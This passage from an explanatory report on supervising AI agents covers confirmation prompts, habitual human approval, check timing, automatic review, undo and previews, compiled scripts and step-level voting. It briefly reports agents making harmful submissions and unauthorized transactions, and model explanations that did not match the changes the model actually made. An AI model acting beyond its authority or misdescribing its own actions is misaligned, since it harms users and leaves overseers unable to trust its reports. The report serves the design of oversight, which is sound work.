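Each of those questions depended on the model recognizing that it should ask. Fixed code can require confirmation without relying on the model's judgment, but only for actions the code can identify. Mandl and colleagues note that OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, requires approval for any tool call marked as destructive, and that Anthropic's Claude Code excludes certain critical deletions from automatic approval. Both safeguards still depend on someone marking the right calls.

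The prompt then helps only if the person reads it. OpenAI's figures cover the questions the agent asked, not the errors users caught. The product also had a "watch mode", which paused the agent on sensitive sites such as email if the user became inactive or left the conversation. Watch mode can keep users at the screen without ensuring that they pay attention.

People are likely to approve an agent's actions out of habit. If 1% of its proposed actions are wrong, someone who always clicks "yes" will be right 99% of the time and save the effort of reading. The complacency experiments described earlier support this only indirectly, because their participants were monitoring instruments or looking for threats, not responding to approval prompts. A high approval rate wouldn't prove that people were approving out of habit, since most proposals from a good agent deserve approval.

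### When to ask

Asking users for confirmation less often could help them take each request seriously, but it also lets errors spread. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people supervise agents through tasks such as booking travel and filling a shopping cart. Seven disliked checking only at the end, when they had to search the whole history for the first mistake. But one said "I'd rather do it myself" about checking every step.

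The researchers then built a model that places checks where they should minimize total time, including the time to find a mistake, correct it and redo the work that followed. They tested it with 48 people, who supervised agents and corrected the agents' errors. The intermediate checks reduced average completion time by 13.5% compared with one check at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them.

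A simplified calculation shows why a moderate number of checks is best. Suppose a task has 30 steps that take 20 seconds each, and each step has a 2% chance of an error. Each check takes 15 seconds and catches every error. If it finds one, the agent repeats all the steps since the previous check.

| When the user checks | Expected time |
|---|---|
| After every step | 18 minutes |
| After every 5 steps | 13 minutes |
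| After every 10 steps | 13 minutes |
| Only at the end | 19 minutes |

The calculation counts only time. If step 12 sends a payment, the check belongs before step 12, whatever the most efficient interval is.

### Asking the model to check itself

Software can also ask the agent to confirm an action. *SEAM* (2026) tested this on web tasks, some of which would cause harm if the agent submitted the final form. The researchers returned each agent to the point just before it submitted the form. They then either let it continue or first asked it to answer "SUBMIT" or "STOP".

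The question reduced harmful submissions by 5 to 12 percentage points and harmless ones by less than 3. Harmful submissions fell by 17 to 27 points when the fact that made the action harmful was on the agent's current page. When the agent had read that fact several steps earlier, in the email containing the request, the question had almost no effect. A designer can therefore improve the check by repeating the relevant facts on the final page, such as "the customer asked for delivery after June 3". The same change would probably help a human reviewer.

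A separate automatic review can do more, at least for a weaker model. Tenten, a website for developers, reports that in OpenAI's internal safety test of computer use, automatic review cut unintended behavior from 22.0% to 4.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 2.4% to 1.8% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. The newer model did better without review than the older one did with it. These figures are secondhand, but OpenAI also says that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely to make unauthorized transactions or lose data.

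*Affora* (2026) tested familiar rules of interface design with agents as the users and found that added confirmation screens made tasks take more interaction, as they do for people. Error messages that explained how to fix the problem helped agents recover. The study didn't measure how many harmful actions the confirmations prevented, so it can't show whether they were worth the extra work.

### Undo and previews

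A preview shows the user an action before it happens, while undo reverses it afterwards. The better choice depends on how likely the user is to notice a mistake without help.

This example uses the email command and the payment model from the earlier calculations. Filing an email by request saves 4 seconds, and a mistake takes 20 seconds to repair. Suppose an undo button cuts the repair to 8 seconds, and a folder preview does the same but takes 2 seconds to read every time.

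The payment model saves 0.50 dollars. Staff miss one error in ten, and each missed error costs 300 dollars. Suppose undo cuts the cost of repairing a noticed error from 5 dollars to 1, and a preview makes the same cut and also reduces the share of missed errors to one in a hundred, but costs 0.10 dollars in staff time per payment.

| | Break-even failure rate for filing an email | Break-even failure rate for paying an invoice |
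|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 1.4% |
| Undo | 50% | 1.6% |
| Preview | 25% | 10% |

Undo is better for the email because the user always notices the mistake and only needs a quick way to fix it. It barely helps with the payments, where most of the loss comes from errors that nobody notices. The preview does help with payments, but only while staff read it. If they approve payments out of habit, the break-even rate returns to about 1.4%, or a little lower because of the extra clicks.

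A preview should show the command itself, not the model's description of it. Hewitt rated the model's explanations for 390 commands and found 12 that didn't match the changes the model had made. Fixed code could instead list the changes as "front door: locked" and "garage door: unlocked", which would give the owner a good chance of spotting a mistake.

Some previews cover a whole piece of work. According to Mandl and colleagues, GitHub's coding agent works in a separate copy of the project and can't approve its own changes. Its mistakes stay in that copy unless a person accepts the changes, so it can work for a long time without asking permission for every step.

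A database can undo a group of changes together, but separate services usually have no shared way to do this. Designers can instead plan a compensating action for each step, such as a refund for a wrong charge. The refund returns the money, but the customer may already have paid an overdraft fee. Actions that no later step can repair, such as sending confidential figures to a competitor, have to be checked before they run.

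### Writing a script once

A model can also write a script before the command goes into use. Someone tests the script, and ordinary software runs it from then on as a fixed action. Mandl and colleagues cite a system called Compiled AI that works this way, and recommend considering the approach before putting a model into a process that runs repeatedly.

Hewitt demonstrated a household version. When told "i need coffee in the morning", the model wrote a routine that makes one latte at 7:00 every day. It had guessed both the time and the type of coffee. If the guesses are wrong, the owner finds out on the first morning and only has to correct them once.

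Suppose instead that the owner asks for coffee each evening and the model gets it wrong 1% of the time. That is three or four bad mornings a year, and nobody can predict which ones. Even if 5% of the routines the model writes contain a mistake, the owner has a small chance of one bad morning, and after that the machine does the same thing every day.

The advantage depends on somebody finding the mistake early. If a script mishandles only February 29, it will pass its first tests and then fail for every customer on the same day. A script also can't adapt to inputs its author didn't expect, such as an invoice with a new layout, so the firm has to send such inputs back to the model or a person.

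Scripts suit tasks that follow a rule someone can write down. For the five-year sales forecast described earlier, a model could write ordinary growth formulas instead of the numbers. Excel would then calculate the same results every time, and an analyst could inspect the formulas. A script of this kind can't judge whether a customer's comment is sarcastic.

### Voting on small steps

When a task does need a model at every step, several attempts can vote on each one. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a rule that keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the model gives the right answer with probability p and always makes the same mistake otherwise, the right answer wins with probability

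P = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If each step is 99% accurate and steps fail independently, a 20-step workflow succeeds 82% of the time. Calling the model repeatedly at each step until one answer is two votes ahead raises the success rate to 99.8%, and takes slightly more than two calls per step on average.

The benefit is much larger in long tasks. At 99.9% accuracy per step, a task of about a million steps has practically no chance of success without voting. It has a 35% chance if the winning answer at each step must lead by two votes, and a 99.9% chance if it must lead by three. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

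The researchers tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. A small model, GPT-4.1-mini, saw only the current position, the previous move and the strategy, and proposed one move at a time. With a margin of three votes, the system made every move correctly.

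The method needed small steps because answers covering many moves would rarely match exactly, and the number of answers needed for agreement would grow exponentially with the number of moves in each. Office work is harder to divide this way because nobody supplies a complete strategy and the steps differ in difficulty. The researchers acknowledge that a short program can solve the puzzle without a model, but they chose the puzzle to test the method.

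Voting also has to happen before any action takes effect. A model can propose a payment in each of three attempts, but ordinary code must then make the winning payment only once.

### When the votes share an error

The formula assumes that each new vote has the same independent chance of being right. In a first test, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 moves, and it got no move wrong both times. But in the full task, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than the one or two expected if votes were independent, and one move took 18 rounds of voting.

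To reduce such shared errors, the system threw away any answer that was unusually long or in the wrong format. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were only around 90% accurate, compared with about 99.9% for shorter ones. When the researchers' software tried to repair badly formatted answers instead, more moves had two wrong votes. The researchers also suggest rewording the question for each vote, so that one unlucky phrasing doesn't cause errors in all of them.

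Voting lowers accuracy on a step that the model usually gets wrong. If the model answers correctly only 10% of the time and otherwise repeats the same mistake, voting until one answer leads by three votes picks the right answer about once in 730 runs. The system would also report a clear majority, which could make the wrong answer look well supported.

Using different models can help if they make different mistakes, but not if the request leaves out information they need. Masood and colleagues asked three models to "turn off the light" in a home with one light in the living room and another on the balcony. All three chose the living room, which would have been wrong for a user sitting on the balcony who meant the light there.
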